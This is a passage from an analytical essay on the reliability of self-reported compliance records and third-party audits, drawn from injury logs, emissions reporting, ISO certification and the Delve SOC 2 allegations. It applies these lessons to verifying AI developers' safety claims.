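The calculation assumes that whether an injury appears in one source is unrelated to whether it appears in the other. This is doubtful, because the same person may fill in both forms, and an injury that a worker never reports to a supervisor will rarely appear in either. If being in the survey raised an injury's odds of being in the compensation files fivefold, the survey would have captured only 37–71% of injuries. However, employers usually answer the survey early in the following year, so some injuries may have been logged too late to be included, and the logs may be somewhat more complete than the survey.

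Other estimates vary widely. Boden and Ozonoff cite a Michigan study that put the survey's detection rate at 32%, possibly because the study matched multi-site companies differently. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the survey misses 20–70% of cases compared with compensation claims, which are themselves incomplete.

Official counts can miss even deaths. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* combined four registers and found 246 fatal work injuries in Norway, 44% more than the labour inspectorate had registered.

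Still, the American survey and the Norwegian importers' self-audits both caught a larger share of failures than Gujarat's auditors did under the old system. The comparison is loose, because a lost-time injury is harder to overlook than excess dust in chimney smoke.

### Ignorance and deliberate omission

Some employers leave injuries out of their logs because they don't know the rules. Boden and Ozonoff point out that filling in the log is a minor task, often given to someone who has never studied the instructions. Employers may wrongly assume that an injury doesn't belong in the log if insurance won't pay for it. Safety+Health's *Not adding up?* reports that some researchers and safety advocates also blame this confusion. In Minnesota, a comparison of logs with claims found that employers had left out disputed claims and failed to update old entries.

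Boden and Ozonoff cite earlier research which found that laws making compensation claims harder to file reduced survey reports of injuries with days away from work by 10%. The survey's rules are national, so those laws should not have changed what employers had to report. Employers may have been confused about the rules, or discouraged workers may have stopped mentioning their injuries.

Other omissions are deliberate. An employer may fear that a high injury rate will bring an inspection, and workers may fear losing their jobs. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed health providers in 2009, about a third said they had been pressured to withhold treatment so that a company could avoid filing a report, according to ProgramBusiness' *OSHA Should Improve Safety Checks*. In response, the U.S. Department of Labor acknowledged that GAO's review had identified worker intimidation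 as a problem.

Workers with less secure jobs also seem to report a smaller share of their injuries. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimated under-reporting at 22.6% for precariously employed workers and 15% for those in standard jobs. Fear may be one reason, but precariously employed workers may also know less about how to report an injury.

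Nobody has established how much of the undercount is deliberate, and Boden and Ozonoff say they don't know the main causes. The cause matters to an auditor because training and clearer forms might fix underreporting that comes from ignorance, but when an employer discourages treatment, no record is created.

OSHA's audits were poorly suited to finding such cases. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) examined how OSHA verified employers' records. Each year OSHA audited about 250 of the roughly 130,000 worksites it surveyed in high-hazard industries, according to Reliable Plant's *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy*. OSHA didn't always require inspectors to interview workers, whose accounts were the only evidence that didn't come from the employer. The audits came about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. In a review from the late 1980s,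 GAO had found that about a quarter of employers in two studies under-recorded injuries.

### Reported emissions and measured air

Many American factories must report their yearly releases of toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. Factories had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops.

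An air monitor is a less exact check than a probe in a chimney, since it also picks up pollution from traffic and from factories that don't have to report. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also tested the reported figures against Benford's law, according to which about 30% of the figures in many natural data sets begin with 1 and under 5% begin with 9. Guessed or invented figures often don't fit this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit it, although the researchers had expected them to, based on the monitors' readings. They concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't show whether a plant lied or guessed, or whether its figure was too low.

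Stricter rules may have made self-reports more accurate. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) applied the same kind of digit test to reports from before and after the EPA tightened its oversight of lead in 2001, and found that the later reports were significantly more accurate. This is weaker evidence than a match with the monitors would be, because figures can pass a digit test and still be too low.

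Some errors made factories look worse than they were. AMSA, an association of American sewage agencies, compared the inventory with sewage plants' monitoring data. It found that factories had reported acids as released even when they had used them to neutralise wastewater, though the correct figure was then often zero. Factories have no obvious reason to exaggerate their pollution, so these mistakes probably came from misreading the rules.

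Measurements of methane, the main component of natural gas, have found errors in the other direction. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) used aircraft surveys of six American regions to estimate that about 3% of the gas produced there escaped, roughly three times the share in the government's national inventory. That inventory is only partly self-reported, because the EPA combines company data with standard leak rates for each type of equipment. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of well-site emissions. A company could therefore apply the standard rates honestly and still miss most of its methane if one tank had a large leak.

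### What firms confess

Since 1995 the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced fines for firms that report their own violations. A fine has two parts, one that recovers what the firm saved by breaking the rule and one that reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the second part entirely if the firm found the violation through systematic self-auditing, disclosed it within 21 days of discovery and corrected it within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

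Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that 91.5% of the violations firms disclosed themselves concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17.0% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations, 511 of them failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The proposed fines, before any reduction, also suggested that self-disclosed violations were less serious than those the EPA found.

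Part of this difference arises because the policy excludes the most harmful violations. The comparison can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many violations the firms found but did not disclose. But a regulator that judged factories only by the violations they disclosed would have seen mostly missing forms and very little pollution. Anyone reading AI companies' disclosures of their own lapses should allow for the same kind of selection.

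A firm's disclosure of its own violations may still help predict its later behavior. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not, matching the two groups on industry and on recent inspections, violations and penalties. After disclosure, accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, fell by 20% relative to the comparison group. This was a drop of about 0.35 releases a year from an average of 1.7.

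The improvement was clear only at facilities with no recent violations on record, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with recent violations, the estimated fall was 7%, which could easily be chance. The evidence that the two groups differed is borderline (p = 0.06).

A more serious problem with the result is that the facilities reported the accidental releases themselves. After a disclosure, inspectors visited 17% less often overall and 23% less often at facilities with clean records. The facilities with clean records showed the clearest improvement, but they also had less reason to fear that an inspector would find an unreported release. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be a decline in reporting.

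Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that disclosed violations also improved their compliance with regulations. This finding is useful because regulators, not the firms, record violations. However, their 2007 draft of the paper raised the possibility that inspectors are more lenient with firms that have confessed.

The threat of inspection affected both whether firms reported their own violations and whether they improved. Toffel and Short review research that found firms were more likely to self-report after an inspection or prosecution, or when the EPA had singled them out for scrutiny. The EPA sometimes used this threat by writing to companies in an industry and inviting them to report violations before inspections increased.

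Firms also need monitoring after they promise to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that firms with poor records were significantly less likely to keep such promises, and concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary deterrence. Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that monitoring firms works better than warning them. The Norwegian experiment with importers is consistent with this, since a letter announcing more audits had no detectable effect.

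Removing the threat of penalties altogether may do harm. Guerrero and Innes compared US states' self-auditing laws from 1989 to 2003 and found that limited legal protection for firms that audited themselves tended to reduce pollution, but sweeping immunity raised it.

### Records that other people depend on

Compensation files are probably more complete than injury logs because an injured worker loses money if a claim goes missing. Workers lose no benefits when an employer forgets to log an injury, so they have little reason to check the log. Even with the financial incentive, Minnesota's compensation files missed about a third of injuries.

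Factories also keep records for daily business that can expose a false emissions report. They need accurate records of what they buy to pay suppliers and of what they sell to bill customers. The National Academies describe how an assessor can estimate how much of a chemical a factory released or discarded by subtracting the quantity in its products from the quantity it bought. The estimate is unreliable when the release is a small difference between two large numbers. If a factory buys 1,000 tonnes and sells 990 tonnes in its products, an error of up to 1% in the purchase figure could put the estimated loss anywhere from zero to 20 tonnes.

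A second record held elsewhere helps even if nobody uses it every day. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, the agency looks for factories that gave it significantly different data under other programmes. A factory that wants to hide a release therefore has to report the same false data in every filing. The comparison can't detect an error that is repeated in every filing, whether it is deliberate or accidental.

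### Trends and starting points

A biased self-reported record can still show whether safety is improving if the bias stays constant. But suppose a company has 100 injuries every year and logs 75 of them in the first year and 60 in the second. Its reported injuries fall by 20%, although it has become no safer.

Comparisons between places have the same weakness. If Washington and West Virginia had identical injury rates, the survey would make West Virginia's look 38% higher, because it counts 76% of injuries in West Virginia and only 55% in Washington. Boden and Ozonoff advise making such comparisons with great caution, if at all.

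A trend deserves more trust when separate evidence supports it. EPA's *Air Releases* shows a 32% fall in reported toxic air releases between 2014 and 2023, driven by lower acid emissions from power companies. Someone could check that fall against records of how much coal the power companies burned. A fall is much less convincing if it appears only in the companies' own estimates, after regulators or customers have started rewarding low figures.

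Self-kept records are more dependable as a starting point for an investigation. The EPA looks for factories whose figures change abruptly, and for those that report the same quantities for more than two years, which may mean somebody is copying last year's form. These checks can reveal careless reporting, but they are less likely to find a firm that leaves out the same release every year and varies its other figures plausibly.

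To find omissions like that, investigators need a list the firm didn't write. They could then apply Boden and Ozonoff's method to an AI developer. Suppose the developer's incident log lists 40 lapses in its filter over a year, outside testers find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The log contains 40% of the lapses the testers found. If it contains the same share of all lapses, there were about 100. The true number would be higher if the developer and the testers tended to notice the same conspicuous failures.

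## ISO certification and the performance of certified firms

Few outsiders can compile a second list of an AI developer's lapses. A customer is more likely to see an ISO certificate, which an auditor issues after checking how a company manages a subject such as quality, pollution or AI. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes the standards but doesn't certify anyone. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) report in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* that more than 600,000 companies had obtained certificates for various management standards by 2002. Researchers therefore had many certified firms to study, though most were manufacturers.

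### How a company earns a certificate

A developer that wants a certificate to cover its filter for biological weapons requests first writes a scope statement, which lists the products, sites and activities that the certifier will examine. If the scope covers only the public developer interface, the auditors have no reason to look at the version of the model that staff use, and a customer who sees only the word "certified" won't know that the certificate excludes that version.

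The first audit has two stages. In the first, the certifier reads the company's policies, risk assessments and internal audit reports to judge whether the company is ready for the second. Auditors then visit, interview staff and check a sample of records. If the company's procedure requires a named engineer to approve every change to the filter, the auditors might pick ten changes and ask for the ten approvals, but they wouldn't have to test the filter by sending it a dangerous request.

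Auditors record a nonconformity when a company's practice departs from the standard or from its own procedures. One missing approval would probably be minor, but months of unapproved changes would probably be major, because they would raise doubt about whether the management system can work as intended. Before the certifier issues a certificate, the company must correct any major nonconformity and the certifier must verify the correction. A minor one requires only an acceptable plan to correct it, so a company can hold a valid certificate while it still has known gaps.

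A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier does a shorter surveillance audit of part of the system at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. Outsiders usually see the certificate and its scope but not the audit report, so they can't tell a company with ten minor nonconformities from one with none. In Lizzeri's model, a certifier without competitors discloses only whether a company passed, but ISO certifiers do this even though they compete.

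A national accreditation body can accredit the certifier after assessing it against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, partly by watching the certifier's auditors at work. That standard bars a certifier from advising a company on its management system and then certifying the same system within two years. Under the standard, the client's fee counts as a potential threat to impartiality, but the client may still choose and pay the certifier. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, so a careful customer has to check who signed the certificate and who, if anyone, accredited the certifier.

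### What the standards leave to the company

ISO's management standards specify how a company should organise its work, not how good the results must be. Under ISO 14001, the environmental standard, a factory has to set objectives, train its staff, assign responsibilities and audit itself. It must commit to obeying environmental law, but Potoski and Prakash point out in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Regulation* (2005) that it doesn't have to show improved compliance. Two factories in the same business could hold the same certificate even if one emitted ten times as much as the other.

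ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies this approach to AI. A company must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people and society, decide what to do about those risks, and review whether its measures work. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave some out if it explains why. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a developer decided that it was acceptable for its filter to miss one dangerous request in five, and documented, tested and reviewed the filter as planned, the auditors might find nothing wrong.

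The standard therefore suits what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review better than an adequacy review. Even a compliance review would be limited, because auditors compare practice with ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's internal procedures. They would check the company's published safety framework only to the extent that the company had included it in the management system.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. Amazon's cloud business had already announced a certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic had announced one in January 2025 from Schellman, an accredited certifier. Google and Microsoft have also obtained certificates for AI products.

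A certificate's value as evidence depends heavily on its scope. Amazon's original certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Auditors could examine how Amazon runs Bedrock without examining the tests that another company ran on its model before release. Microsoft's certificate for 365 Copilot covers an office assistant, not the training of the model behind it. Anthropic described its certificate more broadly, as covering its AI management system, and mentioned testing and monitoring. But Anthropic didn't say in its announcement that Schellman had examined its tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

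ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require such tests by name. The audit covers them if its scope includes model development and the company's own risk assessment calls for them. Even then, the auditors would mainly check whether the company had run the tests and acted on the results as its procedures require, and they might sample other records instead.

### Better firms, or firms that certification made better?

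It's too early to say whether ISO/IEC 42001 changes how AI developers behave. Older ISO standards have been in use long enough to study, but their effects are hard to measure because companies choose whether to seek certification.

Suppose well-run plants have two accidents a year, badly run plants have six, and certification changes nothing. If 80% of certified plants and 40% of uncertified plants are well run, certified plants will average 2.8 accidents a year and uncertified plants 4.4. Certified plants would have 36% fewer accidents only because a larger share of them are well run, which statisticians call a selection problem.

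Selection can also work in the other direction. A company may seek a certificate to reassure its customers after a bad year. If the bad year was partly bad luck, the next year will probably be better, and certification will seem to have caused the improvement.

An experiment could solve both problems by assigning certificates at random, as researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The main studies of certification instead had to match certified firms with similar uncertified ones, follow the same plant over time, or model the decision to seek a certificate.

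### Responsible Care before outside checks

In 1989, the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme without a certifier. Public trust in chemical companies was falling after accidents such as the one in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt the programme. Its codes listed over 100 management practices but, like ISO's standards, set no limit on pollution. One code required members to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper.

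Each year members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. The association did not require an outside check of the report. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same line of business. Companies with higher emissions by this measure were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

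The second finding is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison measures the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped its members than that it had made them worse. The emissions figures were self-reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, and King and Lenox noted that members might have reported more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier.

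The chemical industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the comparison with non-members shows why that fall is poor evidence that Responsible Care worked.

King and Lenox contrasted the programme with one in the nuclear power industry, whose association had twice shared its own assessments with the government regulator, which then ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the industry who can investigate individual firms.

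Responsible Care later added outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since cited a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The new checks may have helped, but King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and can't show whether they did.

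### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001 is a better test of certification because an outside auditor has to approve each certificate. A company may also declare that it meets the standard, but this does not give it a certificate. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking air pollution rules.

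The average facility was out of compliance 11.4% of the time. Certification reduced this by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over the two years. The estimate is imprecise because so few facilities were certified, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from one to 14 percentage points.

To deal with selection, Potoski and Prakash estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, given its size, past violations, inspections and other characteristics, and used that estimate to adjust their comparison of certified and uncertified facilities. Facilities that had been out of compliance for part of 1995 and 1996 were more likely to get a certificate than those that had always complied or never complied, which doesn't fit the idea that the best firms seek certificates.

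This method works best with a factor that affects certification but is not otherwise connected to compliance. Potoski and Prakash used the quantity of pollution a facility emitted. They argued that American clean air rules mostly dictate equipment and procedures, so a plant can emit a lot without breaking them. Their argument is questionable because careless managers might both emit more and break more rules. They report that the result didn't depend on this choice, but without such a factor the adjustment relies on assumptions about how unmeasured factors are distributed.

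The study's great strength is that government officials, not the facilities, decided which facilities were out of compliance. Those officials may still have been more lenient with certified facilities, as Toffel and Short suspected inspectors were with firms that reported their own violations.

*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a companion study of over 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. King, Lenox and Terlaak reached a less favourable conclusion in the same year. They followed 7,899 American factories and distinguished between having an environmental management system and having a certificate for it, which most earlier studies had not done.

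Factories had to tell the government where their ideas for reducing waste came from. King and colleagues counted a factory as having a working management system if it mentioned sources such as internal pollution audits or a formal scheme for employees' suggestions. Certified factories were more likely to have such a system, and factories with one tended to improve the following year. But the researchers found no significant evidence that getting certified brought further improvement.

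They handled selection in two ways. To study improvement, they compared each factory with its own record and controlled for its current performance, which reduces the risk of mistaking recovery from a bad year for progress. To study which factories sought certificates, they modelled first which factories had a management system by 1995 and then which of those 3,300 had a certificate by 2002.

King and colleagues thought their findings were compatible with those of Potoski and Prakash, who had not separated the effect of the management system from that of the certificate. If a factory builds a system to pass an audit, certification has done some good, even though the improvement comes from the system. If the factory already had the system, certification only lets it show other people that the system exists. The data can't fully distinguish these cases, and few factories had been certified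 for long, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the audits.

Buyers can also infer less from a certificate than many people expected, because certified factories tended to be dirtier than others in their industry. Members of the committee behind the standard had told Congress that certification would help to identify companies with excellent environmental records. This would work if certification were like a difficult degree, which employers value partly because weaker students find it harder to get.

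King and colleagues suggest that the dirtier factories had more to gain, both from a management system and from showing customers that they were trying to improve. Factories were also more likely to seek a certificate if their potential buyers were far away or abroad. Those buyers couldn't easily see for themselves whether a factory had a management system, but they could learn it from a certificate. The certificate was not evidence of low pollution. Business customers of an AI developer are in much the same position as those distant buyers.

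### Injuries and poor implementation

ISO 9001 is a quality management standard, but it might also improve safety if it makes work more orderly. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 California companies, matching those that had adopted the standard with similar ones that had not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters' injury rates fell slightly relative to those of non-adopters, but their total injury costs did not.

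Matching controls for differences researchers can measure, such as size and industry. It can't rule out that adopters had more capable managers from the start, and the large difference in survival makes that a real possibility. Even if certification caused the whole fall in injuries, the effect was small compared with the 9% reduction that Levine and colleagues found after randomly assigned government inspections.

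An average can also hide large differences between certified firms. Aravind and Christmann (2011) examined how thoroughly certified plants implemented ISO 14001. According to a summary by Ferron Vilchez (2016), the environmental performance of plants that implemented it poorly did not differ significantly from that of plants without the standard. These poor implementers had also passed an audit, so their certificates did not distinguish them from plants that implemented the standard well.

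Certified plants all chose to seek a certificate, so comparing them with each other avoids bias from that choice. Selection is still a problem, because plants that take the standard seriously may have taken pollution seriously before adopting it.

A systematic review of 94 papers on ISO 14001 by Boiral and colleagues found mostly favourable results, but some studies contradicted each other, and companies varied widely in how seriously they applied the standard. Overall, the research suggests that certification can accompany real improvement, especially where a company changes its daily work to earn it, but none of these studies estimates a detection rate.

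### The auditor makes a difference

A certifier's findings depend partly on which auditors it sends. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Most were for Western brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers obeyed rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. The auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

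| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |

More experienced auditors also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added fewer than the one before. Having a graduate degree made no detectable difference to the number an auditor reported. Auditors reported slightly more violations in unannounced audits than in announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

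Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain these results. The auditing company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and made sure each team had a qualified leader. If so, tougher auditors didn't systematically go to worse factories. But nobody measured factory conditions independently, so this study doesn't give a detection rate either.

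If the effects combine as the statistical model assumes, a mixed-gender team with no returning auditor, paid by the buyer, would report about 21% more violations than an all-male team with a returning auditor, paid by the supplier.

Who paid for the audit made a difference of only 8% on its own, far less than the changes to the audit system in Gujarat. One likely reason is that brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid had less opportunity to choose a lenient auditor than a Gujarati factory did. An AI developer that wants an ISO certificate can choose its certifier, so the 8% may understate the payer's influence on AI certification.

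Auditors also reported fewer violations at factories with each successive audit, with 2.8 fewer in the fourth than in the first. Suppliers may have fixed their problems, or they may have learned what auditors look for. The same doubt would apply if an AI developer's reported nonconformities declined from one surveillance audit to the next.

The finding about female auditors may not apply to AI companies. Short and colleagues suggest that the women who made up most of the factory workforce spoke more openly to female auditors. The finding about training seems more likely to apply, because the courses taught specific skills, such as spotting a manipulated payroll. A comparable skill for an AI auditor would be finding a route to the model that bypasses its filter, which might require more than general knowledge of AI.

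## SOC 2 reports and the Delve case

Companies that buy software in the United States often ask the seller for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, an accountant's signed opinion on how the seller protects its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. In 2026, a leak of several hundred draft reports showed that comparing reports can make them look very suspicious even when each seems sound by itself.

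### Who writes what

Vendors often advertise "SOC 2 certification". In the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains that SOC 2 is an attestation, not a certification, and that state law allows only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) to perform one. A SOC 2 attestation offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

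A SOC 2 report covers up to five categories. Practically all reports include security. The other four categories are availability (customers can use the system when they need it), processing integrity (the system handles data completely and correctly), confidentiality (the company protects business secrets) and privacy (the company treats personal information as promised).

The company first describes its system and lists its controls. Its managers sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are sound. The auditor then tests the controls and writes an opinion. The finished report begins with the opinion, followed by the managers' assertion, the description, and a table of controls, tests and results. The company may add explanations at the end, which the auditor doesn't normally check. Much of a SOC 2 report is therefore the company's account of itself, so readers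 need to know which pages the auditor wrote.

A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually three to twelve months. A developer that introduced a new access rule on 30 June could get a clean Type 1 report dated that day, but a Type 2 report covering January to June would require six months of records.

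For a Type 2 report, auditors often test a sample of records and list an exception for each case where a control didn't work as described. Sometimes nothing triggers a control during the period. If no customer left, for example, the auditor can't test whether the company deletes departing customers' data, and should say so.

The auditor gives an unqualified opinion if the controls met the criteria in all material respects, a qualified opinion if they did except for a problem the auditor names, and an adverse opinion if the problems are pervasive. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

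### How to read an exception

Here is an invented line from the table of tests in a Type 2 report:

| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second engineer approves every software change before release. | Inspected the approval records for 25 of the 412 changes made from January to June. | Exception noted. For 2 of the 25 changes, the approval was dated after the release. |

The auditor found late approvals in 2 of the 25 changes tested (8%). Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be between 1% and 26%.

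The figure of 412 deserves as much attention as the 8%, because a list from the company's own change-tracking software would omit any change an engineer made outside it. The test also checks only the date of each approval, so it would report no exception if an engineer approved every change without reading it.

At the end of the report, the company might explain that both changes were emergency repairs. That may be true, but the explanation comes from the company, not the auditor. The auditor could still give an unqualified opinion if other controls, such as automatic tests of each change, were enough to meet the criterion. Someone who read only the opinion would not learn about the two late approvals.

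### Accurate reports that omit model safety

The company chooses which categories a report covers, according to *What's New With SOC 2* by the accounting firm KSM. The company also writes the list of controls. An AI developer could choose security and confidentiality for the interface customers use to reach its model. The auditor might then test who can read customers' prompts, whether the company encrypts them, and how quickly it disables departing employees' passwords. If the list left out the filter for biological weapons requests, every statement in the report could be true even if that filter had been off for the whole period.

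Some SOC 2 controls matter for a safety framework. Frontier developers typically promise to protect their models from theft, and a Type 2 report whose scope includes the servers that hold the models could be good evidence that they do.

Auditors have begun to extend SOC 2 to cover more of what AI companies do. In a SOC 2+ report, an auditor can cover extra criteria alongside the usual ones, and some firms now offer to add criteria from ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. A developer could use such a report to have its filter tested. But the developer would still choose which criteria to add, and an auditor who tested 25 records could confirm that staff had reviewed the filter's alerts without learning how many dangerous requests the filter had missed.

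### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after leaving MIT. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, and it promised to cut months of work to days. Investors valued it at $300 million, and it says it has more than 1,700 customers.

In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred of those customers, saying that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver (2026) published the detailed case in March 2026 in *Delve*, a long Substack post. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone at a former Delve client who worked with people at other clients.

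| Allegation | DeepDelver's evidence | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delve produced reports from a template | One sentence appears in 493 of 494 draft SOC 2 reports | Overlap is normal, and auditors supply the templates |
| The conclusions came before the evidence | Drafts contained test results while the client's own sections were still blank | Clients edit a draft, then licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report |
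| Delve supplied false evidence | The software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings | These are templates, which clients must review and change |
| Auditors signed without checking | In the cases shown, the final report had the same text as the draft | The auditors are independent, and clients may choose their own |

The answers come from Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, its first public denial. Some employees at DeepDelver's company had not completed their security training or background checks. DeepDelver's most serious claim about false evidence is that Delve marked these tasks as done and attached identical made-up records. If true, this can't be explained by a client forgetting to edit a template.

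DeepDelver also alleges that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient, which are based in India and have little real presence in the United States. An audit firm's location is weak evidence of the quality of its work. DeepDelver's more important allegation is that the drafts already contained a finished opinion with Accorp's licence number beneath it. Development Corporate reports that Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve.

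The price was another warning sign. DeepDelver's company agreed to pay $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate (for information security) and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testing, it would have come to $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company got only an automated scan instead. Factories in Gujarat had also paid their auditors far less than a proper audit cost.

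### What the leaked files can prove

The figure of 493 out of 494 is weaker evidence than it sounds. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes that many reports as "nearly identical", but DeepDelver got the figure by searching for a single sentence about security software on employees' devices. That sentence came from the system description, which the client is supposed to provide, often with help from a company like Delve. The leak also contained test files with client names such as "g" and "sdf", so the 494 files don't represent 494 clients.

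The 259 Type 2 drafts are harder to explain, because their matching text was in the auditor's test results. All 259 stated that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents", with the same missing word. Each also stated that the client had lost no customers and made no significant changes to its key staff during the period.

DeepDelver concedes that 259 companies could all have avoided a security incident. If each had a 99% chance of avoiding one, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 did would be about 7%. It is much less plausible that none of them lost a customer. If each had a 90% chance of keeping every customer for the period, the chance that all 259 did would be about one in 700 billion.

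Almost certainly, then, nobody had based those results on what happened at each client. That would be harmless if auditors later replaced them with real findings. But DeepDelver compared the drafts with final reports from a few clients and found the same text, apart from the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver says the other companies' drafts and final reports match too, but shows only a few examples. Delve could have answered with final reports in which auditors had changed the draft results, but its public statements don't include any.

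The files can't show whether an auditor tested anything. An investigator would need the audit firms' working papers, which should record what each auditor examined and when.

Some facts are no longer in dispute. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* (Kaushik), Delve's chief executive calls the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet". Delve also accepts that it gave clients draft reports and ready-made minutes. Whether independent auditors did real work afterwards is still disputed.

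Delve's account of the leak has changed. In a December email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik told clients that human error had made the document public. By April Kaushik was blaming a "coordinated, targeted cyberattack" by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences. Both could be partly true, since an attacker could have copied a file that was left open. Neither account affects whether the drafts are genuine.

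### Why nobody noticed sooner

Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers and prospective customers who agree to keep them confidential, so a typical buyer would have seen one Delve client's report and had nothing to compare it with. Even side by side, two reports didn't look alike at first, because different logos and company names shifted the same text onto different pages. DeepDelver found the repetition by searching the plain text.

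Many buyers never read the reports. DeepDelver says quite a few large customers ticked a box once they knew a report existed. Chio, whose company sells software for checking suppliers, agrees that buyers tend to ask whether a supplier has a report rather than what it shows.

Other buyers were stricter. They asked DeepDelver's company for documents behind the report, such as the penetration test results, and the company lost several deals when it couldn't produce them. But each of these buyers saw a problem at only one supplier and had little reason to tell anyone else. DeepDelver admits that the company had knowingly given some customers false answers and kept quiet about it, so Delve's clients also had a reason not to complain.

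Confidentiality doesn't explain everything, because some clues were public. Delve's clients published "trust pages" listing their security measures, and DeepDelver analysed 322 of them. Oliver reports in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that 321 showed the same set of SOC 2 controls. Anyone could have compared the pages, but the comparison would have proved little by itself, since Delve says it offers clients a standard set of controls.

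The audit firms were in a good position to notice identical test results, but if the allegations are true, they didn't want to. One apparently honest auditor also missed the problem. DeepDelver describes a report for a well-known client in which a different audit firm had written its own tests and conclusions, but the system description still contained Delve's standard text, including claims about security measures the auditor hadn't tested.

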